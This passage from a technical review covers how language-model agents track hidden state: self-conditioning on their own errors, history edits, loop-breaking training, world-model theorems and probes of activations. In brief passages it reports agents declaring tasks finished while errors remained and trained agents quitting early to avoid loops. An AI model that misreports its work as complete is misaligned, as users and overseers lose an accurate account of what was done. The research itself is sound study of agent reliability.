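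Telling models to check their previous total worked poorly. It helped the Gemma models at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen models made new mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns helped. That was safe because the model needed only the latest total and the next word, but many other tasks depend on older information.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since deciding which step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

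### A wrong value that persists

A single error can also persist because the agent uses it as the starting point for its next step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model wrote several fields, including a running count of the records. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

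Serval then edited one of the model's own lines at about step 100 so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When Serval repeated the experiment and put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

This looks like a simple belief loop. The wrong count determines the next count, which then seems to confirm the first without any new evidence. But a model that was only continuing a numerical pattern would do the same, and the task included carrying the count forward. Serval therefore draws a conclusion about the model's behaviour, not its mechanism.

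In a harder test, Serval put irrelevant text before every record. Over 200 steps, the model made counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. It made none when the correct count also came before each message, but made errors in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the count. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. The model received one in 15 runs. In eight of these, it returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but in four of those eight it later made errors again.

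Adding a list of the record codes that the model had already seen helped it recognise duplicates, but led to counting errors in all 20 runs. Developers whose harness adds a log of past actions to help with one part of a task should therefore check that the log doesn't disrupt another part. They also need a trustworthy source for any value the harness restates. In Serval's experiments, the count came from a program that had the right answer.

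### When false observations help

False information about an agent's past actions can sometimes reduce repetition. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested language models on a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which lock others in place. The agent has to work out these hidden dependencies from which parts move and which don't.

OpenAI's o1 controlled a real robot arm and solved the puzzle in eight of ten attempts, whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. Surprisingly, it reached this success rate within 11 moves with ordinary images but needed 15 with the exact description, even though it misjudged the result of about 22% of its moves with images and only 5% with the description.

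To test whether these misjudgements helped, Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o a simulated puzzle and sometimes reported the opposite of what its move had done. With accurate reports, it succeeded in 23.3% of attempts. Success peaked at about 2.85 times that rate when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again when more were false. GPT-4o also repeated sequences of three or more actions least often at the 40% level, and conditions with less repetition tended to have more successes.

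A false report changes the context, so it may lead the model to try something different, much as random moves help a memoryless robot escape a loop. But the link between repetition and success is a correlation, and there were only 30 attempts at each noise level. The experiment also doesn't show whether the original repetition came from copying, a false belief about the puzzle or something else. Both models date from 2024. With accurate information, a simple trial-and-error strategy modelled on human behaviour solved the physical puzzle every time, so the result is better evidence that the models reasoned poorly than that agents should be given false reports.

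### Training on repeated actions

None of these experiments follows a language model through repeated rounds of acting and training on the results. Chen and colleagues cite RAGEN, a 2025 project which found that multi-turn reinforcement learning can trap agents in repetitive reasoning. Their own experiments show that an agent's repetitive behaviour can also provide the data to correct that behaviour.

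DeLoop searches an agent's past runs for repeated calls that returned nothing new. It pairs each repeated call with the first later action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer the later action in the same context. The method needs neither correct answers nor information about whether the run succeeded. Training on 8,000 such pairs reduced the share of CodeGym tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped from 57.3% to 6.1%.

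Training the agent on its own data reduced looping only when the training pairs identified the loops. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the agent looped in 66.1% of runs before training, 69.5% after training on random pairs of its own actions, and 9.4% after a similar amount of training on about 1,000 of the DeLoop pairs.

Breaking loops did not always help the agent complete its tasks. Success rose from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 25.1% to 25.9% for Qwen3-8B, whose average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five. At points where it had previously looped, the trained 8B model declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, and was no more likely than before to choose the action that had broken the loop.

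It also became less likely to repeat a call when an earlier call had returned a different result, which made trying again reasonable. It tried again in 36.1% of these cases, down from 51.7%. A version trained on a wider range of tasks looped less on two other benchmarks, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, but solved slightly fewer of their tasks. An agent can avoid loops by giving up early, so its loop rate should be read together with its success rate.

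### Cleaning the history while the error remains

If errors in the context cause more errors, a harness could replace them with a clean history, but this wouldn't undo what the agent did. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effects of such edits by stopping agents partway through a task, editing their history, and letting another model continue from the same point.

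In the first experiment, an agent filling the slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 points where this had happened and prepared four versions of the history at each. Then gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 continued from each version. The table shows how many of the next two or three slots that still needed a correct value ended up with one.

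| History given to the model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original history, including the error | 50.1% |
| The original history and a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| The original history and a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| A false history in which the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The grid held the wrong value in all four cases. The false history did worse than leaving the error visible, even though it showed the correct value in the agent's own call. It should have helped if the models were only copying values from their context. The models may have treated the slot as finished and not gone back to it, but that can't fully explain the loss, because most of it was in other slots.

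The comparison is limited because the truthful note came as a user message and the false entry was in the agent's own call, so they differed in source as well as truth. Also, most of the note's benefit was in the slot it named, where it had supplied the answer.

The second experiment used AppWorld's simulated phone apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each agent just after it had changed a database. They then kept or undid the change, and separately made the history report that it had succeeded or failed. The same two models completed the following shares of tasks:

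| Report in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failed | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A false report of success made the models less likely to complete the task, and a false report of failure could make them repeat work. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. This repetition came from a false belief that the change had failed, not from copying past actions.

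Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models in this way, and the behavior of six clearly depended on whether the report matched the database. The failure report also stated that no data had changed, so the two reports differed in content as well as truth, and this may have increased the effect.

Such mismatches also arise without an experimenter introducing them. The agent declared that it had finished in 1,074 of the runs that supplied the grid experiment's starting points. In 393 of these, the grid still held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set.

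### When to keep, rewrite or drop an action record

A harness should keep the record of an action that changed the world or returned information the agent still needs. Without that record, the agent may repeat a payment or a search. If the action was a mistake, the harness should leave the mistake visible and add a truthful correction, as in the grid experiment, unless it can also undo the mistake's effects on the world.

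Replacing a failed call with a short description of the failure makes most sense when the call changed nothing. For a small model, the description keeps the fact that the call failed and removes text the model might copy. The harness must be sure that nothing changed, and a timeout isn't enough to show this because a call that times out may still have made a change. The description should include any detail the agent needs to fix the call, such as the value the tool rejected. There is less reason to remove the original text for large models, because the evidence that it encourages repetition comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

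A harness can safely drop old records if the remaining context contains everything the agent needs from them. In the running-total task, the latest total could replace all the earlier turns if it is correct. The harness can also drop a failed attempt if it restores the world to its state before the attempt, but the agent will then face the same situation that led to the mistake. The agent needs a note about what went wrong, or some randomness in its next choice, to make a different outcome likely.

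## Must a capable agent hold a state estimate

In the classical theory, Åström and Striebel showed that an agent can act optimally using only its belief about the hidden state, which leaves open whether it could do equally well without one. Any agent that performs well when part of the state is hidden still seems to need something like a belief, because an agent that loses track of what it has done may repeat a payment or take the wrong path.

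The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt to prove the stronger claim, and is usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator behaves deterministically. A regulator can do that without modelling anything, for example by always taking the same action.

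### Knowing how the world works

Richens and colleagues prove a more informative result for agents that see the whole state and can pursue many different goals. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and see its first action for each can work out the transition probabilities T. Suppose a robot must try to move right ten times, and must first commit to either "at most k moves will succeed" or "more than k will". If each move succeeds with probability 0.9, a good robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 8 and "at most k" for k = 9 and above. The switch at k = 9 implies a success rate of about 0.9.

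The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. If all its goals concern only the next step, we can't infer anything about T even from perfect performance, so such an agent need not have learned it. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They left partial observability as an open problem.

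*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state. The result holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves and an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. The best policy in the proof makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, so the agent needs to know how the world works but not which state it is in. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden world at all.

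### Bets on what comes next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this difficulty by defining everything in terms of what the agent can observe. A test T = (α, W) is a sequence of actions α and a set of possible observations W. Its success probability, p_T(h), is the chance of observing something in W if the agent carries out α after history h. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for all tests. One way to compute it is from a belief, since the probabilities of the hidden states determine how likely each test is to succeed.

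Each test becomes a bet. The agent says whether W will occur, the environment runs the actions, and the agent wins if it was right. Regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p_T(h) − ½|

The margin m measures how far the test is from a coin flip. A wrong bet adds almost no regret when the margin is near zero and more as the margin grows, so an agent with low average regret must usually be right about the predictable tests. If half the tests have a margin of at least 0.3 and average regret is 0.03, the agent bets wrong on those tests at most 8% of the time.

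To see what this implies for memory, return to the robot in the dark corridor, which starts in cell 1. In one history it issues two "right" commands, and in another it waits twice. It observes nothing in either case. It then switches on its lamp detector and bets on whether the detector will fire. After two "right" commands, the probability is 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.67. After waiting, it is 0.1. If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way after both:

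| Bet after both histories | Regret after two "right" commands | Regret after waiting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fires" | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Coin flip | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Always "silent" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

No strategy gets the average below 0.25, but a robot that remembers which history occurred can get it to zero. Nayebi proves the general version. Take pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and let q be the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges the pair although the test calls for opposite bets with margins of at least γ. Average regret is then at least

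q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

In the example, q is 1 and γ is 0.167, which gives 0.25. The two histories contain identical observations, so a robot with low regret must remember something about its own commands.

The penalty for merging the two histories depends entirely on the tests. If only one bet in ten concerned the detector and the robot's history made no difference to the others, the penalty could be as low as 0.025. If no bet depended on the difference between the histories, there would be no penalty.

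The theorem's memory requirement is also easy to meet. A language model meets it just by keeping the full history in its context, and does not need to estimate anything until it chooses an action.

### How likely, or only which is likelier

Even perfect betting may not reveal an agent's probabilities. Nayebi gives an example with four hidden states. The agent starts in one of two states that look the same. From the first state it will see only zeros, and from the second only ones. Suppose the first state has probability 0.6 in one version of this world and 0.9 in another. For every possible test, the best bet is the same in both versions, because zeros are more likely in both. So an agent could bet perfectly in both while storing only which outcome is more likely.

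Bets with varying stakes do reveal the probabilities. The agent now chooses between betting that W will occur and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. It should prefer the test whenever p_T(h) is greater than λ. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the corridor robot should prefer the detector bet to the first seven after two "right" commands, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the true 0.67. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of such estimates is at most

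2 × average regret + 1 / (4K²)

For ten lotteries and a perfect agent, this limits the typical error to 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15, so a very good agent's probabilities may still be rather imprecise. With a single lottery the limit is 0.5, which an agent could meet by always guessing one half.

Practical tasks can have the same structure. An agent whose payment has timed out should weigh the chance that the payment went through against the cost of paying twice. If that cost varies from bill to bill, the agent needs the probability itself, but if checking is always the right response, it only needs to know that a timeout occurred.

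### What must be in memory at a fork

Richens and colleagues recover a model by varying the goal they give the agent. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, look instead at the agent's memory when nothing tells it which of several worlds it is in. Suppose two worlds pass through the same visible state but require different actions there. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive with different distributions of memory contents. The total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, must be at least

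1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

Here ε is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible, ρ is the minimum chance of reaching the state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards at that time, and g is how much worse a wrong action is. If the agent always reaches the state, γᵗ is 0.9, g is 0.5 and ε is 0.045, then each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. If the two worlds were equally likely, an observer who could read the memory perfectly would identify the right one at least 90% of the time.

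The experiment uses ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent sees its position and knows which arm to take, but one version of the world swaps the agent's up and down controls. The agent can find out which version it is in by pressing "up" and seeing which way it moves. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The last two columns show how often a linear probe of the agent's activations identified the version.

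| Agent | Reached the goal | Probe, first arrival at the fork | Probe, later arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Last few positions and actions | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, positions only | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

The activations distinguished the two versions only after the agent had tried an arm and come back. Giving the recurrent network its past actions as input made no clear difference to its success, perhaps because the agents acted deterministically in these tests and could infer those actions. The 19% success rate exaggerates the need for memory, since an agent without memory could succeed half the time by committing to one arm. Yamin and colleagues attribute the lower score to conflicting training signals, which left the agent hesitating at the fork.

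ForkWorld illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it. The theorem compares the agent with one that already knows the version and so passes the fork only once. An ordinary agent can't know the version when it first reaches the fork, so it can't come close enough to the informed agent's performance for the theorem to apply. The later separation follows more simply, because an agent that has tried the wrong button needs to remember this to avoid pressing it again.

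According to a second theorem, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. The theorem assumes that the memory already contains enough information to estimate the value of goals that test one-step predictions, which is close to assuming the result. In ForkWorld, a decoder using the memory of the recurrent agent that received no action inputs mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common position was wrong 46% of the time.

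### Many tasks do not require memory

These theorems apply to agents that do well on tasks where forgetting hurts performance. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether popular benchmarks contain such tasks. They trained teams of agents with and without recurrent memory in 37 cooperative scenarios, usually described as partially observable, with ten training runs per setting. Memory significantly improved performance in 16 of the scenarios.

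| Group of scenarios | Memory helped |
|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement and communication tasks) | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX (simulated combat) | 12 of 12 |
| MaBrax (robots with several controllers) | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game with hidden hands) | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 0 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 |

The first version of Overcooked, a cooking game, shows every agent the full state, so agents had no hidden facts to recover from memory. Memory helped in exactly half of the remaining scenarios. A task can require memory even when adding it doesn't improve results. Hanabi players need to remember hints, for example, but agents trained with these methods did not learn to use a recurrent network well in that game. Tessera and colleagues therefore present their results as facts about the trained agents, and other training methods could give different results.

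They also measured how much an agent's history revealed about its next action beyond what its current observation revealed. In all 37 scenarios, the history revealed more than it did after they shuffled the actions, even in the fully visible version of Overcooked. An agent's choices can therefore depend on its past even when the task doesn't require memory, as when old frames influenced agents in POPGym Arcade, so traces of the past in an agent's memory don't show that it needed them.

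Narrow training also meant that agents in the Frozen T-Maze lost nothing by ignoring the signal on their usual routes, so low regret on those routes would not show that an agent was keeping track of the signal.

### Only what the action depends on

An agent that needs memory may still not need a full belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent network needs only the part of the belief that determines the best action. In continuous control tasks, they identify this part as the value gradient, which is how much the expected future cost would change with a small change in each component of the state. For example, a controller balancing a robot may not need an exact estimate of how far the robot is leaning if it has a signal for how urgently to correct the lean.

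They work this out exactly for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise. The Kalman filter's best estimate of the state is x̂, and the memory can instead hold

h = P x̂

P is a fixed matrix derived from the dynamics and the costs. If P is invertible, as the update rule requires, h contains the same information as x̂ in different coordinates. The agent may need only part of this information to choose its current action, but it needs the rest to update its memory. So in this case, the value-gradient account changes how an agent might represent its state estimate, but the agent still needs one.

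Leeftink and colleagues tested what six types of recurrent network learn on a nonlinear problem, in which the agent must bring an oscillating system to rest using partial measurements. They used linear probes to predict the value gradient and the true state from each network's memory. Along optimal paths, a linear prediction from the true state explained 87% of the variation in the value gradient, so a memory that tracked the state perfectly would score about 87%. Of the networks trained only on reward, one type scored clearly higher, four scored about the same and one scored lower. Their memories also explained 81% to 96% of the variation in the state itself, so reward alone had mostly produced state estimates. When the memories were also trained to match an estimate of the value gradient, five of the six types exceeded 87%, and their state estimates improved.

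### Memory left in the world

An agent also doesn't need to remember something that its surroundings show. A reader who folds down the corner of a page doesn't need to remember where they stopped. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. It proves that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without making the history less informative about the next observation. Nayebi's theorem is consistent with this, because it compares histories that end in the same observation. If the corridor robot dropped a visible marker whenever it moved, its two histories would end in different observations, so its memory would not have to distinguish them.

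In one set of experiments, agents searched for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only their immediate surroundings. When the grid was empty, simple linear agents needed at least 256 learned weights per action to reach the goal. When a line marked the shortest path, even agents with 16 weights reached it reliably. But the researchers had drawn this line, so it guided the agents without recording their own past.

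A better test used a gradually fading trail left by the agent itself. With the trail visible, an agent with 256 weights per action performed at least as well as a larger agent without it. The evidence was weaker at 400 weights. These agents had no memory of earlier steps in any version of the task, so the experiments measure how large a network must be to learn a route, not how much of its history it stores. The trail showed where the agent had been but not which way it had gone, so it recorded only part of the agent's past actions.

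### Which agents should hold an estimate

An agent should be expected to distinguish two hidden states if they call for clearly different actions, if both were common in training, and if the agent can't tell them apart by looking. Applying this to agents from earlier sections gives different answers for different facts:

| Agent | Hidden fact | Does it need an estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent in unfamiliar houses | Where it has hit walls | Yes, because houses differ and no sensor shows the walls |
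| Walking robot without a camera | How slippery the ground is | Only as far as this affects how it should walk |
| Agent that always picks up the key | Whether it has the key | No, because the answer is always yes |
| Coding agent | Which files exist | No, if it can list them when it needs to |
| Coding agent | Whether it has sent a message it can't look up | Yes, at least when deciding whether to send it again |

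An agent is more likely to hold graded probabilities rather than a best guess if its training included decisions with varying stakes or the option to give up some reward for more information. Even then, the theorems require only that its memory differ between the relevant histories, not that a simple probe be able to read the difference.

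## Reading the state estimate out of the network

Researchers test whether a trained network holds anything like a belief by recording its activations and checking whether a probe can predict the belief from them. They need further experiments to show that the network computed the belief from its own actions or uses it to choose its next action.

### How to build a probe

A researcher who wanted to find the corridor robot's estimate of its position could proceed as follows:

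1. Run the robot for many episodes, recording its activations, observations and actions at every step.
2. Compute the belief at every step from the same observations and actions, using the known transition and observation models.
3. Fit the probe on some of the episodes. A linear probe predicts the belief as b̂ = Wz + c, where z is the vector of activations, and W and c are the numbers that make the squared error smallest.
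4. Measure the error on the remaining episodes.

A common score is R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The fourth step is essential because a linear probe can fit almost any targets perfectly, including random numbers, when activations outnumber training examples (for example, 4,096 activations and 1,000 examples). The test should also use episodes that were not used in training, since neighbouring steps of one episode have similar activations and beliefs.

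*Emergent World Beliefs* offers a reason to start with a linear probe. As *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) points out, the probability of any future event F is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief:

Pr(F | history) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(F | s)

If the agent's way of acting from now on is fixed, a network that stored its belief in a linear form could predict many different events with weighted sums. But the network doesn't have to store the belief this way, so a linear probe can miss an estimate that is there. A small nonlinear probe might find it, but a more powerful probe can also calculate more of the estimate itself instead of reading it from the network.

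### Why the target is the belief

Suppose the corridor robot issues two "right" commands, observes nothing, and one of the commands fails. The robot is in cell 2, but the correct belief gives cell 3 a probability of 0.81. A researcher who compared the robot's estimate with its true position would count this as an error, although no agent with the same evidence could have done better. Across many episodes with the same two commands and no observations, even the best possible estimate would be right only 81% of the time. A low score against the true state can therefore mean that the agent reasons badly or that it has little evidence.

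Fitting the probe to true states is less of a problem than scoring it against them. The true state can be written as a list with 1 for the robot's cell and 0 for the others. The average of this list over all episodes that share a history equals the belief. With enough data, a linear probe fitted to true states by least squares therefore ends up with the same weights as one fitted to beliefs. Researchers can thus fit the probe even when nobody can compute the belief, as in most tasks that language model agents do. They can then check the probe's outputs as probabilities. When it gives cell 3 a probability of 0.8, the robot should be there about 80% of the time. This check isn't enough by itself, because a probe that ignored the activations and always gave each cell's overall frequency would also pass.

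If the robot trained with good wheels and now has worn ones, its estimate may exactly match the correct belief for good wheels. Comparing the estimate with the correct beliefs for good and worn wheels would then show that the robot updates correctly but still assumes its wheels are good.

### Recurrent agents

Lambrechts and colleagues looked for beliefs in five types of recurrent network. In one task, the agent sees a signal at the start of a 50-cell corridor and must turn the matching way at the end. It can't observe how far it has gone, so it has to work this out from its moves.

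In a maze task, researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief, rather than fitting a probe to predict the belief. The agent can be in 102 combinations of position and signal, all equally common under the best policy, so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in the maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other tasks.

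Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. The agent's memory held less and less information about these variables during training. Its information about the relevant variables kept growing long after the agent had reached the best policy. This fits the idea that an agent needs only the part of the belief that affects its decisions.

Part of the correlation could come from where the agents went. An agent that stays near the start has fewer states to tell apart, so its memory and the belief can't share much information. To test the memory elsewhere, Lambrechts and colleagues fed the networks histories produced by noisier policies, including one that moved entirely at random. The amount of information the memory held about the belief still increased during training. Since the random policy never changed, this increase must have come from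 changes in the network. However, the networks held less information about the belief when the histories were noisier.

Mutual information measures how much information a memory holds in any form, including the scrambled form in which Wang, He and Jin's frozen networks kept their past inputs. A high value therefore doesn't show that the memory is organised like a belief. *Echo of Bayes* (2025) comes closer to showing this by using probes to reconstruct the belief itself from the memories of trained recurrent networks. In both environments tested, the reconstructed distributions closely match the correct ones.

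### Networks that predict without acting

The most detailed evidence comes from networks that take no actions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to predict symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its hidden state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step, and an ideal observer updates its belief about that state after every symbol.

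One of Shai and colleagues' models has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. A linear probe of the transformer's 64 activations produced nearly the same pattern, including on the 80% of inputs they had kept out of the fitting. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs to pair each activation with the wrong one, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

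A network trained to predict the next symbol must represent that symbol's probabilities, and its belief about the hidden state might be readable only because it is closely related to them. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. The second bit is random whatever the first one was, but an observer must remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but followed differences in next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

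In this second process, the probe could recover the belief only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. Failing to find an estimate in one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network has none. Shai and colleagues also caution that they found beliefs but did not test whether the network has a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

Two years later, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same structure in six ordinary language models that had not been trained on such processes. Each model read sequences of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and had to infer the pattern along the way. Linear probes fitted near the end of each sequence reached peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs scored extremely low.

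These high scores exaggerate how much the models had inferred. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models simpler sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Probes for the full process's belief still scored surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes, so much of the R² could be achieved without tracking a longer history. For most processes, though, sequences from the full process gave a higher score, and the size of the difference tended to match the theory.

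In one of the four families, the belief and the next letter's probabilities determine each other, so no linear probe could show which one a model represents. In two others, the activations predicted the belief better than the correct next-letter probabilities did. Results for the fourth family were mixed.

The process produced every symbol in both studies, so the networks correctly treated all of them as evidence about the hidden state. Neither study can show whether a model would account for its own command's effect on the present state, or whether it would wrongly treat its own uninformed guess as evidence about that state.

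### Language models that act

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model could see the whole grid, so the correct belief was the true grid. The researchers chose fully visible grids partly because language model agents, including the strongest they observed, did poorly when part of the grid was hidden.

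A small nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly. In 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions but got many walls wrong. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The model may need less of the map once it has chosen a move, and it can still use the grid in its context.

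Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The model may have been acting on a mistaken map, but a map with a misplaced goal will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid better than they fitted the decoded map.

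In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-choice games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player secretly doesn't know a word that the others share. They trained linear probes to predict hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy, an opponent's card or the chameleon's identity. In four of five cases, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

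To find out how much of the calculation the probes were doing, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear predictor directly to the visible record of the game. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because counting the opponent's past choices gives a good estimate. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which require more than a weighted count, so the network had done part of the calculation in those cases.

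They also tested the update itself, which Shai and colleagues had not. Suppose an opponent of type 1 plays action A 80% of the time and an opponent of type 2 plays it 40% of the time. Seeing A should double the odds of type 1, whatever they were before. More generally, the log of the odds should change by

log [π₁(a) / π₂(a)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two types' probabilities of playing the observed action a. Early in a game, the changes in the decoded beliefs correlated well with the correct ones. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-choice games and by turn 3 of the other games. For one model that Sobotka and colleagues examined closely, the early updates were also about the right size and the later ones were too small.

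These updates respond to what other players do. An agent should also update on its own action before it sees the result. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines that step separately by measuring agents' beliefs about a simulated household before an action, after the action but before the next observation, and after the observation. The agents formed a strong false belief as soon as they had acted, and the observation corrected it only slightly. The 100 cases were chosen because the agent had ignored a new observation, so they don't show how often this happens.

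### When information is present but does not guide the choice

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three language models on a five-by-five grid where the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and has to remember the rest. The agents often moved back and forth between the same places. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did this in 81.2% of its runs. Yet a linear probe could recover, with very high accuracy, the part of the map the agent had already seen, so a missing map doesn't explain most of the looping.

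A second probe predicted how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent, according to the map it had seen so far. This is a fair target because it requires no knowledge of unseen walls. The probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one at 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe ranked a worse one first at most 1.8% of the time. In a simulated online shop, the two figures were about 40 to 44% and 8 to 13%.

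Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of each move without reliably using it. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 1,200 maps with the right answers, while the language models had no training on the task. The probe could have learned to combine pieces of information that the models never combine. It wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal, though, because it ranked moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour.

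Sobotka and colleagues measured how many points the models lost through poor choices. In the two-choice games, always making the best choice given the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement. But the decoded belief was about the opponent's strategy, which a linear predictor could estimate almost as well from the visible record. The result therefore shows that the models failed to use information in that record, but not that they had formed a good belief and then ignored it.

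Asking a model about the state can be just as misleading. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied agents that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Background events switched the locks and showed which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. They read the model's estimate by asking it about a file and comparing the probabilities it gave to "locked" and "unlocked". The model's answers and its commands depended on different parts of the context, and giving it an accurate list of the locks did not ensure safe commands.

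Reasoning before each command helped much more, cutting the share of attempted moves and deletions that broke the rule from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3% for Qwen3-8B. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history with a different lock value, the model followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the model's actual history. The estimate guiding these agents was therefore partly in the text they had just written, and a probe of the activations from before the reasoning could have missed it.

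### Controls for estimates based on past actions

The studies so far differ in whether the network acts and in what the probe had to predict:

| Study | Does the network act? | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Yes | Belief, measured as shared information |
| *Echo of Bayes* | Yes | Belief |
| Shai and colleagues | No | Belief |
| Balcells and colleagues | No | Belief |
| Arghal and colleagues | Yes | True grid, fully visible |
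| Sobotka and colleagues | Yes | True hidden facts |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Map seen so far and the value of each move |

None of these results shows how much of the estimate came from the agent's own actions. Four comparisons would help to establish that.

A second predictor should receive everything the agent observed but none of its actions. If it predicts the state as well as the probe does, the agent's estimate may not depend on its past actions at all. This would probably happen with the position estimates of the blind navigation agents described earlier, because a sensor gave them their position.

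In an open grid, an agent's position is its starting point plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, and likewise for up and down. If the network merely stored a list of its moves, a linear probe could compute the position from that list, even though the network had not. Fitting the same kind of probe directly to the list of actions would reveal this. The comparison is more informative in tasks where the order of actions matters. For example, "turn left, then go forward" and "go forward, then turn left" lead to different places, but a simple count of the actions is the same for both. An untrained network that receives the same inputs is a useful additional comparison, since it may also preserve the list.

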